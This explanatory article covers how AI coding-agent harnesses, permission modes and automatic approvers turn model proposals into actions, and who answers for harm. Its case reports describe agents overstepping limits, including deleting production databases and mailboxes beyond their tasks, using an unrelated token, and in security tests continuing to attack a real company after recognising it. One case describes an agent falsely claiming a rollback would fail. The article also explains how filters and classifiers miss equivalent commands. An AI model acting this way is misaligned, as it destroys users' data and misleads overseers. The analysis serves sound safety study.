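# How harness code, permissions and automatic approval shape what AI agents do, and who answers for the harm

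## How a model's proposal becomes an action on a computer

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that carries out the actions the model proposes. The language model ("the model" from here on) can only read and produce text, including requests to use tools. It can write a command that deletes a folder, but the folder stays on the disk until other software runs the command. That software is the harness, sometimes called a scaffold. It is an ordinary program that supplies the model with text, makes tools available to it, checks permissions and executes actions. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, also counts memory, isolated test environments and the loop that keeps the agent running as parts of the harness.

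Coding agents, the most common kind, read files, change them and run commands, usually on the user's own machine. Examples are Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Cursor, Gemini CLI (Google), Copilot in Microsoft's VS Code editor and the open-source OpenCode. Coding agents have also wiped drives and leaked passwords. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

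When an agent destroys something, people who ask how much of it was the model's doing may be asking about cause or about responsibility. A component's causal share is how much the chance of harm changes when someone replaces that component and keeps the rest fixed. A party's responsibility share is how much it should answer for the harm, given its duties, its foresight and its power to prevent the harm. A company could have a large share in one sense and a small share in the other. Estimating either share requires knowing what each part of the system does.

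### One tool call from request to result

Suppose a film editor starts a coding agent in the folder `~/film` and types that her disk is nearly full and the agent should free some space. The folder contains `render-cache`, which holds 40 gigabytes of temporary files that her editing program can rebuild. It also holds the only copies of two finished films, because she once saved them there by mistake. The case is fictional, but the steps are those of current agents. The model first requests a list of folder sizes, the harness runs that harmless command, and then the model produces this:

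```json
{
  "tool": "shell",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "rm -rf ~/film/render-cache",
    "reason": "Delete 40 GB of temporary render files"
  }
}
```

A model proposes an action through a tool call, a structured request that the harness run a named tool with given arguments. Field names vary between products. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without moving anything to a recycle bin.

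1. The user states a goal. She names no folder and sets no limits. Who decides: the user, who also chose where to start the agent and under which account.
2. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will receive: the vendor's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, any instruction file in the project, the conversation so far and the new request. Who decides: the designer (the people who build the harness), for everything except the user's own words and files.
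3. The model produces the call above. Nothing has yet happened to the disk. Who decides: the model, and behind it the company that trained it.
4. The harness parses the text, finds the tool and the arguments, and rejects the call if the format is wrong. Who decides: nobody in particular, since this step is mechanical.
5. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. A permission rule is a setting that allows, denies or asks about a class of tool calls, such as every command that begins with `git push`. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, deny rules come first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match wins. Who decides: whoever wrote the rule, perhaps months earlier. That may be the vendor, the user or a company administrator.
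6. If no rule settles the call, the permission mode does. The harness may show a permission prompt, which is a request that a person approve this one call before it runs. It may pass the call to an automatic approver, a classifier or rule system that decides in place of a person. Or it may run the call at once. Who decides: the user, the approver or no one.
7. The harness runs the command with the user's privileges, so the operating system treats it as if she had typed it herself. Some harnesses run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems a command can reach. A typical sandbox permits changes inside the project folder, so this deletion succeeds. Who decides: the operating system, within limits that the designer and the user set.
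8. The harness returns the output to the model. A successful `rm` prints nothing, so the model receives an empty result and may truthfully report that it freed 40 gigabytes. Who decides: the designer, who chooses how much of a command's effect the model gets to see.

The deletion is a side effect, a lasting change outside the conversation. After the result comes back, the model can issue another call, and this cycle is the agent loop. A session may repeat the cycle hundreds of times, as Zhong and colleagues note, so nobody can give each step the attention a rare event would get.

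It is not obvious whether the agent did something wrong here. Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised. The request to free space covered deleting temporary files, but not the two films that the same command deleted. The model's stated reason was accurate but incomplete. If the harness had asked for approval, the editor would have read a true sentence about render files and quite possibly agreed.

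### Four ways to answer a proposed call

Harnesses handle the sixth step in four broad ways: ask the user each time, allow by rule, send the call to an automatic approver, or skip approval. Claude Code offers all four under separate names, so it is a convenient example for comparing how each handles the same deletion. The details come from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and a later version of the same documentation.

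Manual mode lets the agent read without asking but requires approval for everything else, so the editor sees a prompt. Having to approve many actions makes people less attentive, and harness makers treat this approval fatigue as a security problem in itself. OpenAI writes that the limits of Codex's default mode frustrate users, and that some respond by switching to Full Access, which removes the limits.

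Claude Code's `acceptEdits` mode automatically approves file edits and a short list of common commands, including `rm`, as long as the target is inside the working folder. The render cache is in that folder, so the agent deletes the films without asking. The stricter `dontAsk` mode refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user, unless someone approved it in advance. According to Anthropic, developers who build their own agents with its software kit can also write a function to check calls that neither the mode nor an allow rule has settled.

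In Claude Code's auto mode, reads and ordinary file edits in the working folder pass without review, while nearly all shell commands go to a second model, the classifier, which approves or blocks them. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session by default. To lift such a block, the user has to name the action and its specifics. A user who only asks for more disk space has not done so, and the classifier should therefore stop the agent from deleting those files, though Anthropic adds that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

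OpenAI built its approver on another principle. It calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" in OpenAI's *Auto-review*: the approver takes over only those requests that would have gone to a person anyway. Actions that stay within the sandbox proceed without review. With the same model and the same command, then, Claude Code's classifier examines the deletion of `render-cache`, while Codex's reviewer may never receive it, because the folder sits inside the area where Codex may write. (Codex also filters shell commands, and one of its filters might still catch this one.)

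A bypass mode runs tool calls without permission prompts. In Claude Code, the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns it on, and the command that deletes the editor's films then runs at once. Deny rules still apply, and the harness still shows a prompt when it recognises an `rm` command aimed at a critical path such as the home folder or the working folder. Deleting `~/film` would therefore trigger a prompt, which is refused automatically after two minutes, but deleting `~/film/render-cache` would not. Another setting turns off this prompt too. Codex's equivalent flag, with the alias `--yolo`, removes the sandbox as well as the prompts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

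Anthropic tells users to use bypass mode only on isolated machines without internet access. The first time someone starts an interactive session in this mode, Claude Code shows a dialog that asks them to accept responsibility in advance for actions taken without permission checks. Accepting may increase the user's responsibility share for any resulting harm, but it doesn't change anyone's causal share.

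### Where the main coding agents start

During 2026, several vendors' default settings moved away from asking a person to approve each action. Cursor was the first to change, deprecating its Ask Every Time mode on 22 May and making Auto-review the recommended default a week later, according to the change history in its *Run Modes*. Auto-review immediately runs calls on the user's list of trusted actions, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where it can, and sends the rest to a classifier. New users who want the old behaviour have to choose the Allowlist mode and leave the list empty.

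In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode would become the starting mode on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. By November, auto mode was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Scripted runs, where nobody is present to answer a prompt, start in Manual mode, and the harness refuses any call that needs approval unless a rule or the developer's code approves it.

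Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default. In folders under version control (a system such as Git that records successive states of a project), it recommends a preset that lets it edit files and run commands freely inside the folder, with network access off. Elsewhere it recommends read-only access. The film editor probably keeps no version history of her films, so if she accepts the recommendation, Codex will have to ask before it deletes anything. However, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, an article on an independent site, reports that a version of 20 August removed Codex's most cautious setting, the "untrusted" policy, which prompted for every command that changed anything, regardless of what the sandbox already prevented.

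Microsoft has kept manual approval as the default for Copilot. Its *Manage approvals and permissions* describes three levels: Manual, Assisted (a language model judges each call) and Allow all. But sessions that work in a separate copy of the project always run at Allow all. OpenCode allowed most actions from the start, though its earlier documentation had the harness ask before accessing folders outside the project. The documentation for its second version drops that exception, so paths outside the project need no approval unless the user adds a rule.

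The table lists these defaults. Its last three columns and the entire Gemini CLI row come from Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses.

| Harness | Who answers when a call needs approval, by default | Writes through built-in tools, inside / outside the project | Default filter rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Classifier; in scripted runs, automatic refusal | Ask / ask | About 150 | Optional |
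| Codex CLI | User | Allow / deny | 120 | On, with fallback |
| Cursor | Classifier | Allow / allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | User | Ask / deny | 122 | Optional |
| Gemini CLI | User | Ask / deny | 75 | Optional |
| OpenCode | User, but few calls need approval | Allow / ask (now allow) | 10 | None |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. The third column covers only built-in tools, such as a file editor that the harness itself implements. It leaves out shell commands, which can do anything a built-in tool can do and much more.

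The number of filter rules is a poor guide to protection. A filter matches the text of a command, which, as Zhong and colleagues point out, does not determine its effect. A rule against `rm` does not stop `find -delete` or a line of Python that removes the same folder. Microsoft describes its own automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". It also warns that, although Copilot requires approval for `rm` by default, the harness can approve a command that runs in the sandbox before it consults that rule, so no prompt appears. A user who switches on the sandbox for safety may thus lose the prompt that would have saved her films. Cursor has a separate File-Deletion Protection that can require approval for `rm` even in a mode that would otherwise let it run.

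### What the designer settles before and after the check

Several decisions about the steps before and after the permission check matter as much as the check itself, and the designer makes most of them long before any session begins. The check gets most of the attention because users see it.

One design choice is which tools the agent has. The harness implements its built-in tools, so it can enforce a rule on each file path they touch. Those rules do not cover the programs that a shell command starts, because the harness does not implement them. If the designer offers a "move to trash" tool and no shell, the films can be recovered after the agent deletes them, even with the same model. The agent is also less useful, since agents rely on the shell for whatever the built-in tools leave out, and some researchers now favour designs with a shell and little else.

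Credentials also limit what an agent can do. A credential's scope is the set of operations that a password, key or token permits. If a token can only read a storage volume, the model cannot use it to delete the volume. But an agent on a personal computer usually inherits whatever the user's account can reach, including keys and settings files with passwords in them. Cursor lets its agent read files outside the project without approval by default, and did not add a setting that asks first until October 2026. According to its earlier documentation, OpenCode denied reads of `.env` files, where developers commonly keep passwords. That rule applied to the built-in reading tool, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that printed a forbidden file with a shell command instead. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during environment setup and deletes them before the agent starts,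 so a misguided command cannot read them.

The designer also writes much of what the model reads, which affects what the model proposes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode nudges the model to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Users want this for most tasks, but in the film editor's case, a question about `render-cache` was the most likely way to discover the mistake.

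Models have an input limit, and when a long session outgrows it, the harness shortens the earlier text, a step known as context compaction. Suppose the editor had said at the outset that the agent must show her a folder's contents before deleting it. Compaction might drop that sentence. Zhong and colleagues argue that this affects who is to blame, because a better model might follow an instruction that another model ignores, but no model can follow an instruction that the harness has removed. The same compaction can also weaken automatic approval, which may look like an independent safeguard. Claude Code's classifier rereads the restrictions the user has stated from the transcript at each check, so Anthropic warns that compaction can erase a restriction for the classifier too, and recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

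After a command runs, the user may need to reverse it. Version control helps programmers, and Codex's default sandbox makes the folder that stores a project's Git history read-only, so the agent cannot easily destroy the history along with the work. But Git recovers only the files it tracks, and few people use it to track 40 gigabytes of video. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. With such a system, the editor would see the deletion in a list at the end of the session and could cancel it. Some effects cannot be undone, such as sending a password to another machine.

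### The chance of harm as a product

These steps combine into a simple formula. For a lasting harm to come out of a tool call, the model has to propose something harmful, the proposal has to pass the check, and the effect has to last once the command has run:

P(harm) = P(harmful proposal) × P(it passes the check) × P(lasting harm once run)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula is the chain rule of probability and does not assume that the steps are independent. The pass rate, for example, is the share of harmful proposals that get through, which may differ a good deal from the share of all proposals that do.

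In an invented example, an agent makes 10,000 tool calls. The model proposes a harmful action with probability 0.002 per call, a quarter of those proposals pass the check, and half of those that run do lasting damage. On average, that gives 20 harmful proposals, 5 executed commands and 2.5 lasting harms, or 0.00025 lasting harms per call. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

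| Change (all figures invented) | Harmful proposals | Executed | Lasting harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 0.002 × 0.25 × 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The model proposes harm half as often (0.001) | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| The check passes half as many (0.125) | 20 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Half of the lasting harms become reversible (0.25) | 20 | 5 | 1.25 |
| The user switches to a bypass mode (pass rate 1) | 20 | 20 | 10 |

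The company that trains the model can halve the harm. The designer of the harness can also halve it, in either of two ways. The user can quadruple it by changing one setting, without any change to the model.

Because the expected number of harms is a product, the shares of harm attributed to the model and the harness can add up to far more than 100 per cent. Replacing the model with one that makes a tenth as many harmful proposals cuts expected harms from 2.5 to 0.25, a drop of 90 per cent. Keeping the old model but giving it a harness with a pass rate of 0.05 and a lasting-harm rate of 0.1 cuts them to 0.1, a drop of 96 per cent. Anyone who reports that a certain percentage of agent accidents is "the model's fault" therefore has to state what replacement they compared it with and what they held fixed.

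In practice the factors are harder to separate than the algebra suggests. As well as the model, the proposal rate depends on instructions, tool descriptions and compaction, all of which the designer controls. The pass rate depends partly on the user's patience, since a harness that asks for approval too often may push people into a bypass mode, with the result shown in the last row of the table.

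Retries also change the odds, because the model usually learns when a check refuses a call and can propose another route to the same end. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of passing, three attempts would give a 58 per cent chance that at least one got through. That figure only illustrates the risk, since real attempts are unlikely to be independent: a classifier that rejects one deletion will probably reject a similar one. Claude Code's auto mode limits retries by going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In a scripted run with nobody to ask, the blocked call still does not run, but the agent carries on working.

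## Case reports of agents deleting data

Agents have deleted real data in much the same way as in the film editor's case, and the data's owner or a vendor has published an account of several of these deletions. Each case raises the same questions about what the model proposed, what let the proposal through, what made the damage hard to undo, and whom each party blamed. One of the fullest records comes from PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car-rental businesses.

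### PocketOS

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software and data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, which he describes as the most capable and most expensive model on the market. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane recounts that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before they reach the live one ("production"), when it encountered a credential that did not match what the system expected. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a storage disk that holds a service's data.

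Deleting a volume requires a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains from the command line. The agent then used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway instructions. By Crane's account, the production database and its backups were gone nine seconds later.

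It is unclear whether the film editor's agent overreached, because she had asked it to free space. Crane had not asked for any deletion, and he had made the token for a different purpose. Whatever else went wrong in his case, the model proposed something well outside its task.

#### The date and the recovery

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane posted about it on Saturday 25 April, writing that it had happened the previous afternoon and that Railway had promoted its tools for agents on 23 April, "the day before our incident". Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, but Sunday was the day after the post.

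On Saturday the loss looked permanent. The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old, so reservations and new accounts made since then were gone. Customers were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

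On Sunday, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer is back "with all their data". News reports of three months of lost reservations describe the situation on Saturday, before the recovery. In the end, PocketOS and its customers suffered about two days of disruption and had to do a great deal of manual work.

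The 30 minutes also run from when the two men made contact, not from the deletion. Crane writes that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes, and he quotes Cooper's reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Later in the same post, he complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still had no answer from Railway on whether it could recover the volume.

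The companies also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concludes that Railway kept the copies on the same disk as the original. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. He says the deletion request cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the customer's interface. If he is right, the data survived throughout, but only Railway's staff could reach it, so Crane could not restore it himself on Saturday morning.

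#### Whether anyone approved the command

A check in Cursor or at Railway could have stopped the request, but Railway's API had none. According to Abdelwahab, the API had always run the operations that authenticated programs requested. Software that deploys code automatically depends on that behaviour. On Railway's website, by contrast, people had 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion before it became final.

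Nobody has established whether Cursor asked for approval before the command ran. Crane does not name the run mode he was using, and his complaint that there was "no confirmation step" is about Railway's API. Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces Cursor's documentation as it stood in June, two months after the deletion. In that version, Run Everything mode runs every tool call automatically, and Allowlist mode runs actions on the user's list without approval, so a user who had listed `curl` would have seen no prompt. If Crane was using a mode that asked first, he or a colleague approved the command.

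Indirect evidence suggests that nobody approved the deletion. Crane cites Cursor's advice about human approval for privileged operations as a safeguard that failed him, which would be an odd complaint if he had just approved the deletion himself. He also told ABC News that people had built every tool for a human in the loop, and asked what happens when there isn't one. This is an inference from his remarks, but Cursor could probably settle the question from its records. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Leib's report includes no reply from either company.

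Cursor's Auto-review, which became the recommended default about a month after the deletion, might have sent the command to its classifier. It is hard to guess whether the classifier would have flagged it as dangerous. The command contained the word `volumeDelete`, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and the task concerned staging.

Crane had put safety rules in the project's configuration, and Cursor gave the model its own instructions. When asked afterwards to explain the deletion, the agent quoted one of these rules, which bans destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a Git command, so the rule did not literally cover it, though its purpose plainly did. The rules were also only text in the model's context, and Crane himself calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

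#### Which parts of the story have support

Railway confirms the main facts. Abdelwahab prints the same `curl` command and agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it on a production volume. There is weaker evidence for why the agent deleted the volume. In the explanation Crane published, the agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. A model can write a plausible explanation of an action even when something else caused it, so this explanation is weaker evidence than Crane believes. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* likewise advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot itself.

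Most other accounts of the incident add no independent evidence. *Incident 1469* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, summarises the reporting and refers readers to Crane's post. ABC News also introduced an error by describing Cursor as Railway's product, when the two are separate companies.

#### Who blamed whom

Crane blames both vendors and considers Railway's failures "arguably worse". He says the protection against destructive actions that Cursor advertises did not work. He faults Railway for not requiring confirmation, for storing backups with the data, and for tokens that he calls "effectively root", meaning that any token can do anything. He said he would write separately about how much responsibility the model bears. He accepts little blame himself, writing that he would never have stored the token had he known it could delete a volume.

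Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a token that carried full permissions, which places the problem on the customer's side. In the same statement, he acknowledged that the agent had reached an old part of the API that lacked Railway's delayed deletion. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious, and the easiest path produced a token with access to the whole account.

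The two descriptions of the tokens differ less than they seem to. The levels Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there, except in a separate system through which outside applications obtain detailed permissions from the user. The list does not include a token that could change domains but not delete volumes, which is what Crane thought he had. A token limited to the staging environment might still have saved the database, depending on how the two environments shared the volume.

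Railway also had reason to foresee the danger. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as the API documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the website. Customers could have learned of this difference from the documentation, but only Railway could remove it.

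#### Railway's change to delayed deletion

Railway removed it within days. By the time Abdelwahab published his account on Tuesday 28 April, volume deletions through the API also had a 48-hour delay, and Railway had delayed the deletion of the backups. Railway's changelog for 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), attributes the change to the incident. The delay was still in force in August, when a customer complained in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that every method of deleting a volume reported success but the volume stayed in place. Railway's support bot answered that the volume was already scheduled for deletion and that nobody could shorten the wait.

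Under the new rule, the model could still have found the token and sent the request, but Crane could have cancelled the deletion from the website. The change affects only the last factor in the product, the chance that harm lasts once the command has run. Customers who do want to delete a volume must wait two days. The delay applies only to deletions of whole volumes, so it does not cover an agent that connects directly to a database and erases its tables.

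Railway's other protections bear less directly on this incident. According to Railway, its command-line tool refuses to delete files on a volume when an AI agent runs the command, so a person must run it. The agent at PocketOS bypassed that tool and called the API with `curl`. After the incident, Cooper also promoted a product called Guardrails as topical. The two Guardrails policies that Abdelwahab lists as available restrict public domains and public network connections, and neither concerns deletion.

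Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving agents access to outside tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent receives short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He claims this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue", but that is true only if the agent has no other way to reach the account. A developer who connected Cursor to this server but left an old account-wide token in a file would still have the problem PocketOS had.

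### Instructions that no software enforced

Rules like Crane's had failed in this way before. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application on Replit. Replit is a website where users describe the software they want and an agent writes and hosts it. About nine days in, Lemkin reported on X that the agent had wiped his production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

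Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the system, and had told the agent to ask permission before doing anything. According to messages from the agent that he published, it found the database apparently empty and ran `npm run db:push`, which changes a database's structure to match the program's code. The agent could reach the live data because Replit did not yet separate development and production databases. The freeze existed only in the conversation, and Lemkin complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce one.

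The agent wrote that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recovering the data.

Lemkin blamed Replit, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute this. He called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and offered a refund. He also announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, make it easier to restore a project, and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. All three are changes to the software around the model, so Masad apparently thought Replit could prevent a repeat without waiting for a model that obeyed freezes more reliably.

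In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. The agent started deleting messages in bulk, and may no longer have had her instruction when it acted. She sent it orders to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, so she ran to the computer to shut it down.

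Yue had tried the same routine for weeks on a small test inbox, where it had worked. She wrote on X that her real inbox was so much larger that it triggered context compaction, and that OpenClaw lost the instruction to wait when it shortened the conversation. That fits the way compaction works and would put much of the cause in the harness, but confirming it would require examining the text that the model received just before the first deletion. The agent later claimed to remember the instruction and to have violated it. This does not settle whether the instruction had been lost, because Yue had asked about it by then and so put it back in the conversation.

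The instruction was also the only check she describes. OpenClaw's access to the mailbox let it delete messages without a permission prompt. If it could only have read and labelled messages, it could not have deleted any after losing the instruction. The damage was probably the mildest of these cases, since mail services usually keep deleted messages in the trash for some time. Yue blamed herself, calling it a rookie mistake and saying that success on the test inbox had made her overconfident.

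### People who let the agent proceed

Alexey Grigorev's case differs from these because he saw the destructive command before it ran. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and related subjects. He described the incident in an early 2026 post titled *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. His platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud service.

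Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website onto AWS with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. He had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing resources as absent and began to create duplicates. He stopped the process and asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete them.

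Then he copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent put it into use, so Terraform's record now described the live course platform. The model then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the record, arguing that this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought it reasonable for Terraform to remove resources it had created. He let the command run, and it removed the platform's database, network and servers. The database held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

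Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". According to Grigorev's timeline, the wipe came from a Terraform command run with automatic approval, which skips that question. So he saw the model's reason but did not study the list of resources, which would have revealed the mistake. The film editor would have been in a similar position if she had seen a prompt.

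AWS deleted the database's automatic snapshots along with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, which accounts for the extra 10 per cent in the title of his post. AWS staff then found a snapshot that his account did not show, and they restored the data about a day after the deletion, including one table with more than 1.9 million rows. Railway had also held a copy that its customer could not see.

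Grigorev blamed himself, with some reason, for relying too heavily on the agent. By his own account, the model had advised him to keep the two websites' infrastructure separate, but he combined them to save a little money. If he had taken the advice, `terraform destroy` would have deleted much less. Afterwards he moved the state file to shared storage, turned on protection against deletion, and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and runs anything destructive himself.

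Amazon's own engineers had a similar accident, but the company's published account is very different from the press's. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent Kiro to make changes to an AWS system in December 2025. According to the newspaper, the agent decided it was best to delete and recreate the environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Employees told the paper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening. They also said that the company gave such tools the same permissions as their operators, and that nobody had to get the second person's approval normally required for such a change.

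Amazon answered the same day with a statement titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. The company attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It said the event affected one service, a tool for examining AWS costs, in one of its two regions in mainland China, and that no customer had enquired about it. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was false.

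The two accounts of the December incident overlap more than their headlines suggest. Amazon disputed how serious the interruption was and what to call its cause, but in that statement it did not give a different account of what Kiro had done. It told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual change.

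The last argument concerns how much each cause contributed to the harm, and it is only partly persuasive. An engineer with excessive permissions could certainly have deleted the environment by hand, but would first have had to think it a good idea. Tighter access would have prevented the harm, as Amazon argues, but a person or a different model might not have proposed the deletion as often. Amazon's response concentrated on access, introducing mandatory peer review for production changes, which would apply to people as much as to Kiro.

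### The cases compared

The table sets out the five cases according to the links in the chain. Its last column gives each party's own view.

| Case | What the model proposed | What let it through | What made it hard to undo | Whom each party blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | A change to the database's structure during a freeze | Access to live data; the freeze was only text | The agent's false claim that rollback would fail | Lemkin: Replit. Replit: itself |
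| Kiro, December 2025 | Deleting and recreating an environment | Broad permissions; no second reviewer | The service stayed down while staff restored it, 13 hours according to the press | Employees: lax oversight of the tool. Amazon: user error |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Deleting email in bulk | Full mailbox access; the instruction to wait probably lost in compaction | Orders to stop from a phone had no effect | Yue: herself |
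| Grigorev, early 2026 | `terraform destroy` with the wrong state file | Grigorev agreed; Terraform skipped its own question | AWS deleted the visible snapshots too | Grigorev: himself |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleting a volume with a token from an unrelated file | Account-wide token; no confirmation at Railway; Cursor's mode unknown | Immediate deletion; backups invisible to the customer | Crane: Cursor and Railway. Railway: the agent, the token and its own API |

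In all five cases, the model proposed something that a careful engineer would have questioned, and the agent had more access than the task required. The parties who accepted blame mostly changed access, approval or recovery afterwards. Those changes show where they could act quickly, but they are weaker evidence about cause, since a customer can edit a permission setting in a minute but cannot retrain Claude.

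### What case reports cannot establish

Most of these accounts come from the person who suffered the loss, and nearly everyone who wrote one had something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers before he published. Railway and Amazon sell their own agents, and Abdelwahab's account of the deletion also introduces Railway's products. Grigorev and Yue are more convincing about who was to blame because they wrote against their own interest, but their technical diagnoses could still be wrong. The PocketOS case is better corroborated than most because the customer and the host agree on the command, the token and the target. The public record has no account from Cursor, the party that could describe the permission check.

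Other reports are harder to check. In *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, published on a Russian security news site on 30 July, Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it. According to Antipov, backups saved only part of the data, and the developer learned how much damage unlimited permissions can allow. If so, the loss was more lasting than at PocketOS. But this second-hand account is weaker evidence than a first-hand one that includes the command, the permission mode and the vendor's reply.

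Even a perfect record of one accident would not settle what caused it, because nobody reran the events with a component replaced. Crane stresses that he was using the best model available, to forestall the objection that a better one would not have deleted the data. Someone could test whether the model or the permissions made a difference by rebuilding his staging task, with the mismatched credential and the stray token, and running it many times with several models and permission settings. Models vary from run to run, so one accident doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 would delete the volume in most attempts or in one out of a thousand. A rate near one in a thousand would make the model look fairly careful but would still leave a business like PocketOS exposed if enough people ran similar tasks.

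Case reports are also a skewed sample, because people write about deletions that happened. In the earlier invented example, the check stopped 15 of 20 harmful proposals, and two or three did lasting damage. Someone who read only the reports of those two or three would conclude that the check always fails, because each of them got past it. That reader would also learn nothing about the sessions in which the model stopped to ask before deleting anything.

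Better safeguards make the sample even more lopsided. Railway customers can now cancel an agent's deletion within 48 hours, and those who do lose nothing and have little reason to post about it.

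## Test runs that reached real systems

During 2026, agents in several security tests attacked real organisations. Developers who test a model usually keep the transcript of every run, so they can also count the runs in which nothing went wrong, which Crane's story could not include. Some of the testers have published such counts.

Most of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of information on the machines of an invented company and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Since attacking is the task, a model overreaches only when it attacks something outside the exercise. It can tell where the exercise ends only from the tester's instructions and what it finds along the way.

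### Networks that the testers thought were closed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. The Claude models went through a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had forced their way out.

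Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines, which came from Irregular, a Tel Aviv testing company, were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Its prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information. For these tests Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses with its released models, though the models kept their safety training.

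Three models were involved, and they reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking an invented company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke in. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

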